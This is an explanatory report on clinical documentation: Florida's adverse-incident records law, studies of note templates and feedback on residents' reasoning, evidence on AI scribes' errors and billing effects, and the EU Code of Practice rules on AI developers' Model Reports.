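In November 2004, Florida voters approved Amendment 7 to the state constitution, which gives patients a right to see a hospital's or doctor's records about "any adverse medical incident." The term covers negligence and other acts that harmed or could have harmed a patient, including incidents that a peer-review committee examined. Patients can ask for records of incidents involving other people, but the provider must protect those people's identities.

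The amendment, which trial lawyers backed, was part of a wider fight over malpractice. On the same ballot, voters also approved a measure backed by doctors that limited lawyers' fees.

The state legislature then passed a law that narrowed the new right. In *Florida Hospital Waterman v. Buster* (2008), the Florida Supreme Court struck down parts of that law and held that the amendment applied to records created before voters approved it. As a result, some doctors who had spoken to committees under a promise of confidentiality lost that protection.

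Hospitals next invoked the 2005 federal Act. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida*, a family suing over a woman's severe neurological injury asked for the hospital's adverse-incident records. The hospital produced some and withheld others, arguing that the withheld records were patient safety work product and that federal law overrode the amendment. A state appeals court agreed in 2015, but the Florida Supreme Court reversed in 2017. It held that placing records in the hospital's patient safety system did not make them confidential if Florida law required the hospital to create or keep them. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

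Later in 2017, in *Edwards v. Thomas*, the Florida court held that the amendment also covered reports by outside experts a hospital had asked to review a doctor's work.

The *Charles* ruling does not make everything that a Florida hospital sends to a patient safety organization discoverable. Analysis that a hospital does voluntarily, and only to send to the organization, has a stronger claim to federal protection than an incident report that state law requires. The decision also does not bind federal courts or other states' courts when they interpret the Act.

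Researchers could in principle use Amendment 7 to test whether confidentiality makes doctors more candid. If it does, Florida's reviewers should have become more guarded after 2004, or at least after the 2008 ruling, while reviewers in similar states did not. Researchers would need to compare what doctors said in reviews before and after the change, preferably alongside what they said about the same cases in private. There seems to be no such published comparison, and one would be difficult because it would require access to privileged records from before the change.

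Counting incident reports would be a poor substitute. The number could drop because staff had become afraid to report, or because fewer patients were coming to harm. It could also stay steady while the contents of the reports changed, if staff kept reporting every patient fall and wrong dose but stopped suggesting causes.

### Does protection make doctors more candid?

The general case for confidentiality is plausible. *Nature, Characteristics, and Reported Experiences of Medical Malpractice Disputes Among Egyptian Physicians* cites research in Egypt suggesting that physicians may support disclosure in principle but worry about the consequences, especially where legal protection is weak. This is evidence that doctors want protection, but not that they would say more if they had it.

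Doctors who are protected from lawsuits still have other reasons to stay silent. In the Turkish survey, 95.1% of doctors worried about the financial cost of a malpractice claim, and 43.9% worried about their reputation with family, colleagues and others at work. A privilege could ease the first worry, but a doctor at a morbidity and mortality conference still has to discuss her mistake in front of the colleagues whose opinion of her she worries about. Only 26.8% of those surveyed expected their employer to support them if a patient sued. Lorenc and colleagues found that fear of lawsuits seemed to affect clinicians more when they felt unsupported by their institutions and peers. A hospital that wants doctors to speak openly may therefore need to treat them fairly after a mistake as well as keep the minutes secret.

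Defenders of the privilege argue that patients lose nothing by it, because without confidentiality doctors would not make the candid statements that lawyers want to read. On this view, Florida's patients gained access to records that would gradually become less informative. The argument is strongest for a doctor's speculation about her own mistakes, which she has little reason to write down if a lawyer may see it. It is much weaker for a basic account of what happened, because the hospital needs that account to treat the patient and may have to report it by law.

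Injured patients have a serious objection to the privilege even if it does increase candor. The patient whose X-ray was delayed may have to sue to find out why, relying on a note that gives a misleading reason while the clinic keeps the real one in its committee minutes. The secrecy harms her and mostly benefits future patients. Lawmakers could reduce that harm by requiring hospitals to tell patients the facts and the main reasons for a decision, and protecting only the discussion of how to improve. This rule would still be hard to apply to the broken machine, because the patient should know about it, but admitting it is also the kind of candor the privilege is supposed to encourage. Confidential reports of AI incidents could be divided in the same way.

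## Redesigned notes and feedback on written reasoning

Hospitals have also tried to improve the patient's note itself, which confidential review leaves unchanged. They have usually given doctors a better template, and have sometimes told them how well they explained their decisions. Most of this research comes from teaching hospitals, where interns and other residents write many of the notes.

### What readers of hospital notes want

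Payne, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes*, studied 4,938 daily notes from two University of Washington hospitals. The notes averaged 886 words, more than half of them in the assessment and plan. Doctors commonly copied yesterday's assessment into today's note and added to it, so the section grew during a patient's stay. The most heavily templated sections (allergies, medications and laboratory results) made up only 22% of the average note, so removing every imported result would still leave long notes.

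Access logs for 250 of the notes showed an average of 16 views each, by administrators as well as doctors and nurses. Doctors and other prescribers read a note more often if its author signed it before noon, but the time of signing made no difference to how often nurses read it. Colleagues cannot see a note until the author signs it, and 29% of the notes were still unsigned at 4 p.m. A note that takes all day to write may therefore come too late for some of the people who need it.

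In focus groups, nurses and other staff said they liked detailed notes. They wanted more information about the plan for getting the patient home and wanted the laboratory and radiology sections deleted. Hospital leaders wanted to keep the medication list. Residents used the note to remind themselves what to do next, and hospitalists disagreed about whether a daily note should also preserve the history of the whole stay. These are the views of a few groups at one institution, but they suggest that some readers would be happy with a longer explanation if the note contained less data.

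Payne and colleagues suggest that dictation might bring more of the patient's story back into the note. In the controlled trial *Using voice to create inpatient progress notes*, raters found no significant difference in quality between 100 notes from doctors with a voice system and 100 from doctors without one.

### Less imported data and more prompts

*A Prescription for Note Bloat* (Kahn, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known template trial. Doctors at two University of California hospitals, in Los Angeles and San Francisco, designed a template for interns' daily notes, and hospitals in San Diego and Iowa then adopted it. Like most of the later redesigns, the template imported as little data as possible and prompted the intern to type something new.

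Suppose the woman who fainted from dehydration is on her second day in the hospital. An ordinary template might insert every blood result since she arrived. The redesigned template inserted "I have reviewed all the labs from today. Pertinent labs include…" and left the intern to finish the sentence. If the intern writes that the patient's kidney tests are normal again after the fluids, the next reader learns which result mattered. But the template can also make the note false, because it inserts the first sentence even if the intern looked at only one result.

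Each hospital gave its interns a lecture on note-writing and encouraged, but did not require, them to use the template. The researchers compared 200 notes from the autumn of 2013 with 199 from the following spring. At the three hospitals that measured length, the average note fell from 361 lines to 265. Interns also signed their notes over an hour earlier, at 2:10 p.m. on average. The share of notes that reported only the relevant test results rose from 29% to 63%.

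Three teaching physicians rated each note on the PDQI-9. Average scores rose by 0.3 or 0.4 points out of 5 on all nine qualities, including accuracy and succinctness. The gains were so even that the raters may simply have liked the new notes and scored them higher on everything. They were involved in the study and knew which notes used the template. They also agreed poorly with one another (the intraclass correlation for the total score was 0.14).

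The raters' answers to yes-or-no questions are more useful for judging reasoning. The share of notes saying whether the patient was getting better or worse rose from 35% to 46%, and the share that dealt with relevant results in the assessment and plan rose from 79% to 88%. These are modest gains in the part of the note where reasoning belongs. The share mentioning a discharge plan or expected length of stay rose much more, from 47% to 78%, but some interns may just have been completing the checklist at the end of the template, which included discharge planning.

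Interns also get better at writing notes over a year, which could explain some of the improvement. Kahn and colleagues reply that in the spring, notes written with the template were shorter and scored higher than notes written without it. But interns chose whether to use the template, and the more careful writers may have been more likely to use it. Iowa's results fit that explanation. Interns there used the template for 79% of their notes, and those notes scored higher than the rest, but the hospital's overall scores did not improve significantly. In San Diego, interns used the template for only 21% of notes, partly because they relied on the imported results that cluttered their notes when presenting patients on morning rounds.

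Pediatric studies found similar gains and gaps. *The Effectiveness of a Bundled Intervention to Improve Resident Progress Notes* (Dean, Eickhoff and Bakel, 2015) compared 25 notes by pediatric interns in Wisconsin with 25 by the next year's interns, who had a new template and a class on using it. The average score on a checklist rose from 9.7 to 11.7 out of 17, and the share of notes with an uncluttered vital signs section rose from 4% to 84%. Copying did not improve. The share of notes with a newly written assessment fell from 48% to 28%, although with so few notes this could be chance.

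The Wisconsin raters agreed almost perfectly (0.96), probably because most of their questions were about things anyone could see on the page. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that their checklist was less suited to measuring how well an intern had thought about the data. Clutter is easier to agree on than understanding, so the most reliable measurements in these studies are the least informative about reasoning.

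Kahn and colleagues also describe a larger study of pediatric residents, in which a simplified template made notes shorter but residents finished them later in the day. Shorter notes do not always score higher. In *Medical Student Note Quality on a Pediatrics Core Clerkship Differs by Service*, general pediatrics notes on the students' template had a median of 72 lines and a PDQI-9 total of 35 out of 45. Notes on the residents' template had 143 lines and scored 39. The published tests compared hospital services, not templates, so the longer template may not be the reason for the higher score.

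New York University (NYU) went furthest in removing imported data. *Novel Note Templates to Enhance Signal and Reduce Noise in Medical Documentation* (Feldman, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) describes NYU's template, which contains links that open the patient's results beside the note. The doctor reads the results there and types what matters, and the links disappear when she publishes the note. In the first three months, daily notes written with the template were 45% shorter than daily notes had been before. The researchers did not measure quality.

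New templates at the University of California, Davis, cut the copied share of residents' daily notes from 54.7% to 32.7% but made the notes only 8% shorter, according to *Time and Note Characteristic Effects of an Electronic Health Record Template* (2024). Multiplying the averages suggests that the text that wasn't copied grew by about 1,500 characters a note, some of which may be new writing and some template text. Residents spent 3.6 minutes less on each daily note but saved no significant time on admission notes. The paper suggests this may be because admission notes need more interpretation and reasoning, which the templates did not target.

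A hospital that mainly wants to save time may have physicians type less of each note. In *Saving Time for Patient Care by Optimizing Physician Note Templates*, a newborn unit replaced typed text with links that filled in automatically and, where possible, with pick lists.

Nobody knows how long the improvements last. The Davis researchers measured notes four months after introducing their templates, the NYU researchers stopped after three months, and the four-hospital trial ended with the academic year. Teaching hospitals get new interns every summer, so a lecture's effect fades unless someone repeats it. At Davis, use of the template for daily notes rose from 50% to 69% after new interns saw a live demonstration, but the researchers did not report whether those interns' notes were better.

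### Putting the assessment first

Weed's SOAP format follows the order in which a doctor is supposed to think, with her conclusions at the end, so a colleague has to scroll through the history and test results to find out what she decided. The APSO format moves the assessment and plan to the top and leaves the supporting information below. A nurse could then stop reading the note on the woman who fainted after its opening lines, which might say, "Dehydration, improving with fluids. Home tomorrow if she can stand without feeling dizzy."

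*Effect of Outpatient Note Templates on Note Quality* (Epstein, Cofrancesco and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized trial of a template built this way, which also moved the patient's account into the assessment and made less useful items less prominent. Thirty-six internal medicine residents documented the same simulated visit, 19 with a standard template and 17 with the new one. Randomization makes this better evidence of cause than a before-and-after study, though the trial was small and nobody was blinded.

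Notes on the new template averaged 103 lines, compared with 285 on the standard one, but took about as long to write. Faculty reviewers rated them better organized (4.5 out of 5, compared with 3.3) but less accurate (2.6, compared with 3.9) and less useful (2.8, compared with 4.0). Total quality did not differ significantly.

The low accuracy ratings are surprising, because a shorter note contains fewer statements that could be wrong. The reviewers may have counted missing information as inaccuracy, or residents may have made mistakes with an unfamiliar format. The trial also changed several things at once, so the order of the sections may not have caused the gains or the losses. The trial does show that a note can look better and be much shorter while experienced doctors find it less useful.

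### Forms that make notes more complete

Structured forms are good at getting doctors to record specific facts. O'Driscoll, Condell and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Acute Orthopaedic Admission Note Documentation Standards at a Tertiary Centre*, introduced a standard form for injured patients at a hospital in Galway, Ireland. They compared 50 notes written on the form with 50 written without it. The doctors were not told that their notes would be checked.

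| Item | Notes without the form | Notes with the form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the patient had other injuries | 48% | 100% |
| Alcohol use | 42% | 94% |
| Housing | 62% | 94% |
| Vital signs | 28% | 70% |
| Examination of other body systems | 14% | 74% |
| Management plan | 100% | 100% |

Some of these items matter a great deal. Doctors often overlook a second injury in an older patient, and a form that asks about it may prompt them to check. O'Driscoll and colleagues also say that knowing about a patient's housing helped staff arrange home care early.

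The researchers checked only whether each item was in the note. The increase in recorded examinations of other body systems could mean that doctors examined more patients thoroughly, or that they filled the space without doing the examination, as some of the observed emergency residents seem to have done. Every note already had a management plan, so the form could not improve that figure, and the checklist had no item for whether the plan came with reasons.

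Residents at an eye clinic in Detroit recorded different things after the layout of their software changed. In *The effect of electronic health record software design on resident documentation*, Rodriguez Torres, Huang and colleagues (2017) checked 331 charts by 17 residents for 30 items that guidelines recommend for patients with dry eyes. The clinic upgraded its software partway through. The new version had a visible field for the openings of the tear ducts, and residents recorded them in 82% of charts, up from 3%. It also moved smoking exposure behind a dialog box, and recording fell from 99% to 79%. Neither version filled in these items automatically.

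The "mouse click fatigue" that Rodriguez Torres and colleagues blame for the declines can't be the whole explanation. Residents had to open a dialog box to record the skin examination in the old software, and they still recorded it in 94% of charts. The figure dropped to 56% when the new version had no specific field for it. Residents seem to need a reminder to record an examination as well as an easy way to do it. The charts do not show whether residents also examined patients differently.

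Structured recording can improve notes even when it makes them longer. *The Impact of Structured and Standardized Documentation on Documentation Quality* compared outpatient notes at several centers and found that scores on a 100-point quality scale rose by 20% with structured recording. Structured notes were significantly longer, but raters found them more concise. Eight of the 11 elements on the scale improved significantly, but the plan of care did not.

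Some templates supply a ready-made plan for a particular diagnosis. In *The Impact of Diagnosis-Specific Plan Templates on Admission Note Writing Time*, these templates cut pediatric residents' writing time by 23%. Supervisors spent no more time editing the notes, so the plans were probably acceptable. But a reader can't tell from a standard plan whether the resident thought about the patient or only picked a diagnosis from a menu.

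### Feedback on written reasoning

Templates change what doctors are asked to write, but residents get little feedback on how well they write it. Schaye and colleagues say that supervisors are short of time and have different standards for good written reasoning.

NYU tried to solve this with software. Before it used a language model to score separate parts of a resident's reasoning, it had a simpler program that rated each admission note as high or low quality and showed the rating on a dashboard. Schaye, Kudlowitz and colleagues describe a pilot of the dashboard in *Increasing Feedback on Residents Clinical Reasoning Documentation Using Machine Learning* and say the next step is to train faculty to use it more consistently. A rating can't help a resident if nobody discusses it with her, and she can't learn what to add from "low quality" alone.

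By 2023, NYU had introduced its new templates and piloted the dashboard, but its residents' reasoning scores had fallen, for reasons that remain unclear. Although the comparison wasn't designed to test either change, it shows no sign that either led residents to explain more.

Newer language models can write comments, not only give scores. *Education Research: Quality of Narrative Feedback Generated by a Large Language Model*, a small pilot, compared a model's comments on medical students' assessments and plans with comments by faculty. Experts who did not know the source of the comments found no difference in quality and judged all 20 of the model's comments medically accurate. The students were working on teaching cases, and the pilot did not test whether their next notes improved.

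*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a 2026 randomized trial, provides the strongest evidence that software can improve what clinicians write. The software advised clinical officers, who treat patients but are not doctors, on their decisions. Reviewers assessed the notes from 2,000 visits. With the software, notes had 74% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 71% higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan.

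The clinicians may have made better decisions, explained the same decisions more fully, or written down the software's reasoning as their own. Any of these would raise the ratings, but the last would make the note a less accurate record of what the clinician was thinking.

Continued feedback from people can make notes more complete. *Standardized Neonatal ICU Progress Note Template and Feedback System* reports that a neonatal intensive care unit combined a template with repeated audits, staff discussions and a manual for newcomers. Compliance with seven key points rose from 35% to 81%. This approach suits a hospital with high staff turnover better than a single lecture does, but complying with a list is different from explaining a decision.

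In *How to Teach Good EHR Documentation and Deflate Bloated Chart Notes* (AMA Journal of Ethics, 2025), Frayha recommends templates that import less data and put the assessment first. She cites a study in which medical students given such a template and a class on note-writing wrote notes 35% shorter than a control group's, and raters found them more accurate and better organized. She also suggests taking templates away and challenging trainees to write the shortest note that conveys the essentials. Without a template, they would have to decide for themselves what matters. Frayha adds that these changes will achieve little unless insurers, billing departments and risk managers demand less documentation.

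*Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes* (Chen, 2026) proposes that supervisors judge a trainee's note by how well it reminds its author, informs colleagues, meets legal and billing needs, and educates the patient. Neither this rubric nor the blank-screen exercise has trial results to support it.

Feedback based only on the note can also reward a wrong reason. If a supervisor asked the doctor with the broken X-ray machine for more detail, she could improve her score by making the wrong reason more persuasive. A supervisor who had been on duty that day could ask her about the machine, so feedback from someone who knows the case may help more than a better scoring program.

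### Which repairs have the best evidence

The ranking below reflects how confident we can be that each practice has the effect listed. The practices aimed most directly at reasoning rank low, partly because researchers have found it easier to count lines and completed fields than to assess reasoning.

| Practice | Best-supported effect | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Giving an item a visible field | Doctors record it more often | Fairly strong. Large changes in several settings, but mostly from before-and-after studies that did not check whether entries were true |
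| Importing less data | Shorter notes | Fairly strong. Similar results at several hospitals, and a small randomized trial of a template that also changed the order |
| Software advice during the visit | More notes with an appropriate diagnosis and plan | Moderate. One randomized trial, which leaves open whose reasoning the notes contain |
| Prompting for fresh input | Slightly more interpretation of results | Weak. Part of a package that included teaching, with unblinded raters |
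| Putting the assessment first | Better organized notes | Weak. One small simulation, with lower ratings for accuracy and usefulness |
| Scoring written reasoning and reporting the score | No established effect on later notes | Very weak. Pilots only |
| Writing from a blank screen | None established | Untested proposal |

Hospitals could test the prompts fairly easily by randomly giving half of their new interns a template that asks why they chose the leading diagnosis. Raters who don't know which template each intern used would score only the assessments. Repeating the scoring a year later would show whether the interns still gave reasons or had started using a stock sentence.

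## AI scribes

An AI scribe is software that records a consultation and drafts a note from what people said. Hospitals buy scribes mainly to save time, but a recording might also make notes more faithful. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office, cites a survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for notes or billing codes rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026.

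### From the microphone to the signature

The table follows the woman with the cough through a visit with a scribe. The errors are invented.

| Step | What happens | How the note could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recording | A phone or computer picks up the conversation | The doctor notices that the patient is breathless but doesn't mention it |
| Transcription | Speech recognition turns the audio into text and labels the speakers | The husband says "I smoke," and the transcript gives the words to the patient |
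| Drafting | A language model picks out the medical content and arranges it under headings | The draft omits that the cough began after the lisinopril |
| Editing | The doctor reads the draft, adds to it and deletes from it | She overlooks the line about smoking |
| Signature | The note enters the record under her name | A colleague assumes she chose every word |

In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) played recordings of four simulated family practice visits to six scribes on the Canadian market and found errors of these kinds. Two scribes often failed to tell speakers apart when more than two people talked, and their notes attributed someone else's statements to the patient. All six left out details. Three replaced specific terms with vaguer ones, so that a "Colles fracture," a particular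 break of the wrist, became "fracture" or even "dog fracture." Three listed information under examination findings although nobody had examined the patient.

The researchers still rated every scribe's notes good or excellent. They recorded only whether each type of error occurred, so the study gives no error rate. A better transcript did not always lead to a better note, since one scribe with an excellent transcript wrote a weaker note than two whose transcripts had more mistakes.

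Detailed error counts come from GPT-4, an older general-purpose model. Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024), in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, gave it the transcripts of 14 simulated visits, three times each. The notes averaged 23.6 errors per case, and 86% of the errors were omissions. Only 53% of the facts on the researchers' checklist were right in all three versions. Those rates are now out of date, but omission was also the only type of error that all six products made in 2025.

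### Time saved and note length

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac, Turner and colleagues randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two AI scribes or to their usual methods for two months. Compared with the usual methods, time spent writing notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla but did not change significantly with Microsoft's DAX. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so the average may understate the time saved when they did use one. They reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally," based on their impressions rather than a count.

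A second randomized trial, at the University of Wisconsin, gave a scribe to 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in three waves. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that the scribe saved 0.34 hours, or about 20 minutes, per eight-hour day after the most extreme observations were removed. A much larger study without random assignment compared 1,809 doctors who adopted scribes with 6,772 who did not. The adopters spent 16 fewer minutes, or about 10% less time, on notes, according to AusDoc's *AI scribes cut time spent note-taking by 10%, JAMA study suggests*.

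Studies have found both longer and shorter notes with AI scribes. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, observers timed family doctors before and after they started using a scribe. Documentation took 42.7 seconds less per consultation, but notes got longer, with more examination findings and plans and fewer symptoms. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, notes written with a scribe were 690 characters shorter after adjustment for differences between patients, or about 6% of the average length without one. *The STREAMLINE Pilot Study on Time Reduction and Efficiency in AI-Mediated Logging*, a small randomized trial, found a 35% fall in median note length that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.38).

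The difference may depend on how long notes are without a scribe. Emergency notes written without one averaged more than 11,000 characters, and a draft based on a conversation could well be shorter. Such a draft could also be longer than the few lines a busy family doctor types by hand.

### What doctors change in the draft

The most detailed evidence on editing comes from an emergency department in Melbourne. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) compared the transcript, draft and final note for 248 patients. The hospital offered the scribe to 63 doctors, and 20 used it. The scribe's maker supplied the software and is listed among the authors' affiliations.

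Doctors added a median of 50 words to each draft and deleted a median of zero. Across the study, they added 18,140 words and deleted 2,274. The published totals are slightly inconsistent, since these changes should have produced about 60,000 words of final notes, but the paper reports 54,140. Depending on which figure is wrong, doctors wrote between a fifth and a third of the final text.

Akhlaghi and colleagues then used language-model software to check whether each addition was already in the transcript.

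| Section of the note | Additions | Already in the transcript |
| --- | --- | --- |
| History of the complaint | 195 | 158 (81%) |
| Management plan | 193 | 148 (77%) |
| Impression (the doctor's assessment) | 154 | 147 (95%) |
| Past history, social history and medications | 330 | 269 (82%) |

Most additions therefore restored or reworded something the scribe had recorded. This matters most for the impression, where doctors had already said aloud nearly everything they added. The draft had left out their judgment or put it in words they didn't like.

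Doctors may have deleted little because the drafts contained little that was false, or because they skimmed the drafts. The researchers could not tell which, because they did not time the doctors. Their estimate that the scribe saved 35% to 41% of documentation time assumes that doctors read every word of every draft at an average adult's speed.

### Whether the assessment gets better

If a scribe saves the doctor typing, she could spend the time explaining her decision. The Wisconsin trial offers only indirect evidence on this. Its researchers used a language model to score 7,966 notes on a five-point scale. The notes scored highest for being comprehensible (4.99) and organized (4.90), and lowest for synthesis, or how well they integrated and summarized information (3.97). Afshar and Baumann give no comparable scores for notes written without the scribe, so the weakness may predate the scribe.

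*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* directly compared only 18 pairs of scribe and clinician notes on the same appointments. Raters found the scribe's notes more thorough than the clinicians' (4.56 vs. 3.94 out of 5) but slightly less accurate (4.67 vs. 4.83). A note can be more thorough without explaining the diagnosis any better.

At Yale, first-year medical students wrote a note on a simulated patient, and 47 of them revised it after seeing an AI scribe's version. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar, Wright and colleagues, 2026) found that the average score for the assessment barely changed, from 79.3 to 78.7 out of 100. More than half of the students said the scribe's note left out important details. Scores for stating the main complaint fell, probably because the scribe's version of that section usually didn't say how long the symptoms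 had lasted.

The Yale researchers made students commit to their own judgment before showing them the software's. Doctors normally see the software's draft first, so the study is better evidence that people can use a scribe's note critically than that they usually do.

### Scribes and billing levels

Billing has risen among doctors who adopted AI scribes. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared adopters with other physicians at the University of California, San Francisco. Each adopter gained 1.81 relative value units (the units Medicare uses to price a doctor's services) and saw 0.8 more patients a week, according to Becker's *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs*. The extra visits explain some of the gain, but the researchers could not tell whether the rest came from more care or from fuller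 notes and coding. The adopters were also volunteers, so they may have differed from the other physicians in ways that affected billing.

Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* reports that the data company Trilliant Health found more high-level outpatient codes at six health systems after they adopted AI scribes. At Riverside Health in Virginia, clinicians using a scribe recorded 14% more of the diagnoses that insurers use to adjust payments for how ill patients are, according to Digital Health Insights.

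An AI scribe could raise billing honestly by recording a problem that the doctor dealt with but would have forgotten to write down. There is some support for this in Wisconsin, where notes written with the scribe matched the billed diagnosis better than other notes did (6.87 versus 5.94 out of 10). But the score only compares the note with the billed diagnosis, and a note can match the diagnosis and still be false. To check whether the notes are true, reviewers would have to compare them with recordings of the visits, as researchers did when they sent actors to doctors' offices.

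Vendors promote AI scribes as a way to increase revenue. *Policy brief*, an article on scribes and coding, quotes one company's claim that its product "drives revenue-cycle performance." Insurers have responded too. In October 2025, Cigna began paying for many mid- and high-level visits at one level lower unless the note clearly supports the higher code. In 2021, doctors lost their financial reason to list body systems, but they now have a financial reason to let software describe complicated decisions at length.

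### Reasons nobody said aloud

Recording the visit should reduce one kind of false entry. The emergency residents often listed body systems they had not asked about, and a scribe that drafts only from the conversation has no basis for listing them. There seems to be no similar observation study of notes written with AI scribes, so this is still a prediction. The doctor can also paste the old template text back in before she signs. Examinations remain a weak point because a sound recording can't confirm them.

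The note is even less reliable as a record of her reasons. Suppose the doctor with the broken X-ray machine tells her patient only, "Your chest is clear and you have no fever. We'll leave the X-ray for now." The scribe might draft, "Chest X-ray deferred because the chest is clear and there is no fever." Every fact is in the transcript, but the scribe added the word "because." Without a scribe, the doctor had to write the misleading reason herself. Now she only has to leave it in, and she may not notice it, because she often does defer X-rays for that reason.

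GPT-4 made related additions in the 2024 study. One note described the weight loss of a patient with a breast lump as intentional, though nobody had said so, which made a possible sign of cancer look harmless. Another said that a patient with heart failure had not been taking her medication as prescribed, which had not come up either. Additions made up 10.5% of the errors, or about 2.5 per case. These examples explain facts about patients, whereas the X-ray sentence explains a doctor's decision. Nobody seems to have measured how often current scribes add reasons for doctors' decisions, which would mean asking doctors whether the reasons in the drafts were theirs.

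A doctor can prevent the problem by saying aloud what she thinks. The Melbourne transcripts suggest that many doctors do, at least about the diagnosis, but some of them dictated part or all of the note to the scribe, so their words may have been meant for the record and not for the patient. In Wisconsin, patients said their clinicians explained things more clearly when using the scribe, but only 20 of the 856 patients invited took part in those interviews. In the general practice study, neither patients nor doctors noticed better communication.

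Even a doctor who talks more during the visit may leave out things the note needs. She might reasonably choose not to mention an unlikely cancer to a frightened patient, although the next doctor would want to know she had considered it. She can improve the note by dictating that thought after the patient leaves, but then she is doing the explaining that the scribe was supposed to do for her.

There is also little direct evidence on how often doctors approve drafts without checking them. In the general practice study, a doctor had to review every summary, and the drafts often missed non-verbal cues, which a doctor can add only if she remembers them. A doctor might also correct an obvious error such as "dog fracture" but approve a plausible reason that she never had. Researchers could plant a few errors and invented reasons in drafts of simulated visits, then count how many the doctors remove.

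### Whether anyone keeps the recording

Such checks are easier when the audio or transcript survives. According to GAO, some tools may not store either, which limits a hospital's ability to assess accuracy itself, and practices vary among vendors. Akhlaghi and colleagues needed the transcripts saved by the software to discover that doctors had already voiced most of their additions. If a clinic keeps only the signed note, a later reader cannot tell what the patient said, what the software wrote or what the doctor changed.

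Clinics have good reasons to delete recordings. They contain everything a patient said, including things that don't belong in a medical record, and a security breach could expose them. A clinic might therefore keep only a random sample for a few months, with patients' consent, and have someone compare it with the drafts and the signed notes. It would need to repeat the comparison because vendors can change a scribe without warning. Afshar and Baumann point out that a hospital has no guarantee that the scribe it tested in week 2 works the same way in week 15.

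## AI safety records required by law and published by developers

Companies that build large language models, the kind of software that drafts a scribe's notes, began keeping safety records voluntarily. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* states in its findings that the major developers have made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all developers give consistent and sufficient information. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since adopted rules on what developers should record.

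The rules call for three kinds of material: items, raw evidence and reasons. Items, such as a release date or a summary of test results, are things an official can tick off. Raw evidence, such as a model's actual answers, lets readers draw their own conclusions. Reasons explain decisions, such as why the company released the model.

### The EU Code of Practice

The most demanding rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Companies can sign the code to meet their obligations under the AI Act, and the chapter applies to signatories with the most advanced models. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that the obligations it covers would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Those that don't sign must still meet the obligations in some other way. The chapter sets no fines, so any penalty would have to come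 from the Act itself.

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office. Measure 7.2, headed "Reasons for proceeding," requires the report to include:

- a detailed justification for why the model's risks are acceptable, with details of the safety margin
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- a description of how the company decided to go ahead, including whether governments, outside evaluators or others influenced the decision

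The safety margin allows for error. For example, the company may have tested the model less skillfully than a determined attacker would, or users may find a way around its safeguards.

The failure conditions let a later reader see what would show that the decision was no longer sound. The last line of the invented note about the cough, in which the doctor planned an X-ray if the patient was still coughing in four weeks, serves the same purpose. If one of the failure conditions is met, Measure 7.6 requires the company to update the report. These requirements go further than US billing rules, under which CMS let doctors leave even the diagnosis implicit.

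Under Measure 7.3, the company must report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks and explain how it ran and scored each evaluation. It must also describe its uncertainties and the limitations of its safeguards. For each relevant evaluation, it must attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs.

The samples give the AI Office some direct evidence to check the written record against, which readers of medical notes rarely have. To get comparable evidence, researchers had to send actors with hidden recorders into doctors' offices.

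Five random samples will usually expose a common fault. If a software bug spoiled 40% of the test runs, the five would include at least one spoiled run 92% of the time. But if a model does something dangerous in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing it in five samples is about 5%, and the AI Office would need 69 samples for an even chance. The AI Office can ask for more, and the company must also include any run that materially affects how someone would understand the risk, though the company's own staff decide which runs those are.

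The Code requires outside evaluators to test the model too, unless it is no riskier than an earlier one or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The company attaches any reports from the evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. The AI Office therefore often has a second account of the model, as the court in the car crash case had the triage nurse's note as well as the physician's.

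Required content alone can make a Model Report long. A company that runs 40 relevant evaluations has to attach at least 200 samples, and one sample may record many steps of a task. To limit repetition, the Code lets a company refer to information it has already sent, and sometimes cover several models in one report. With each update, the company must include a changelog of what changed and why, so the AI Office doesn't have to compare versions word by word, as researchers did to measure redundancy in outpatient notes.

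### When the company writes its reasons

A company must normally give the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If it is acting in good faith, it may take up to 15 business days longer, provided it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must include the justification required by Measure 7.2 but need not include the test results required by Measure 7.3, so the AI Office may receive the justification three weeks before most of the evidence.

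This stops a company from waiting until after the release to work out its reasons, but the report can still be written after the decision. Measure 4.2 lets a company proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, but it doesn't require anyone to write down that judgment when they make it. Staff could spend the last week before a launch writing a justification for a decision executives had already made, much as doctors "backfilled" notes to fit the billing format.

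Measure 10.1 leaves even more room for writing things up later. It asks signatories to keep track of the "processes, measures, and key decisions" in their risk management, but they don't have to keep this information in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks for it. Some record from the time should exist, perhaps an email or meeting minutes, but an official may end up reading a summary written a year later.

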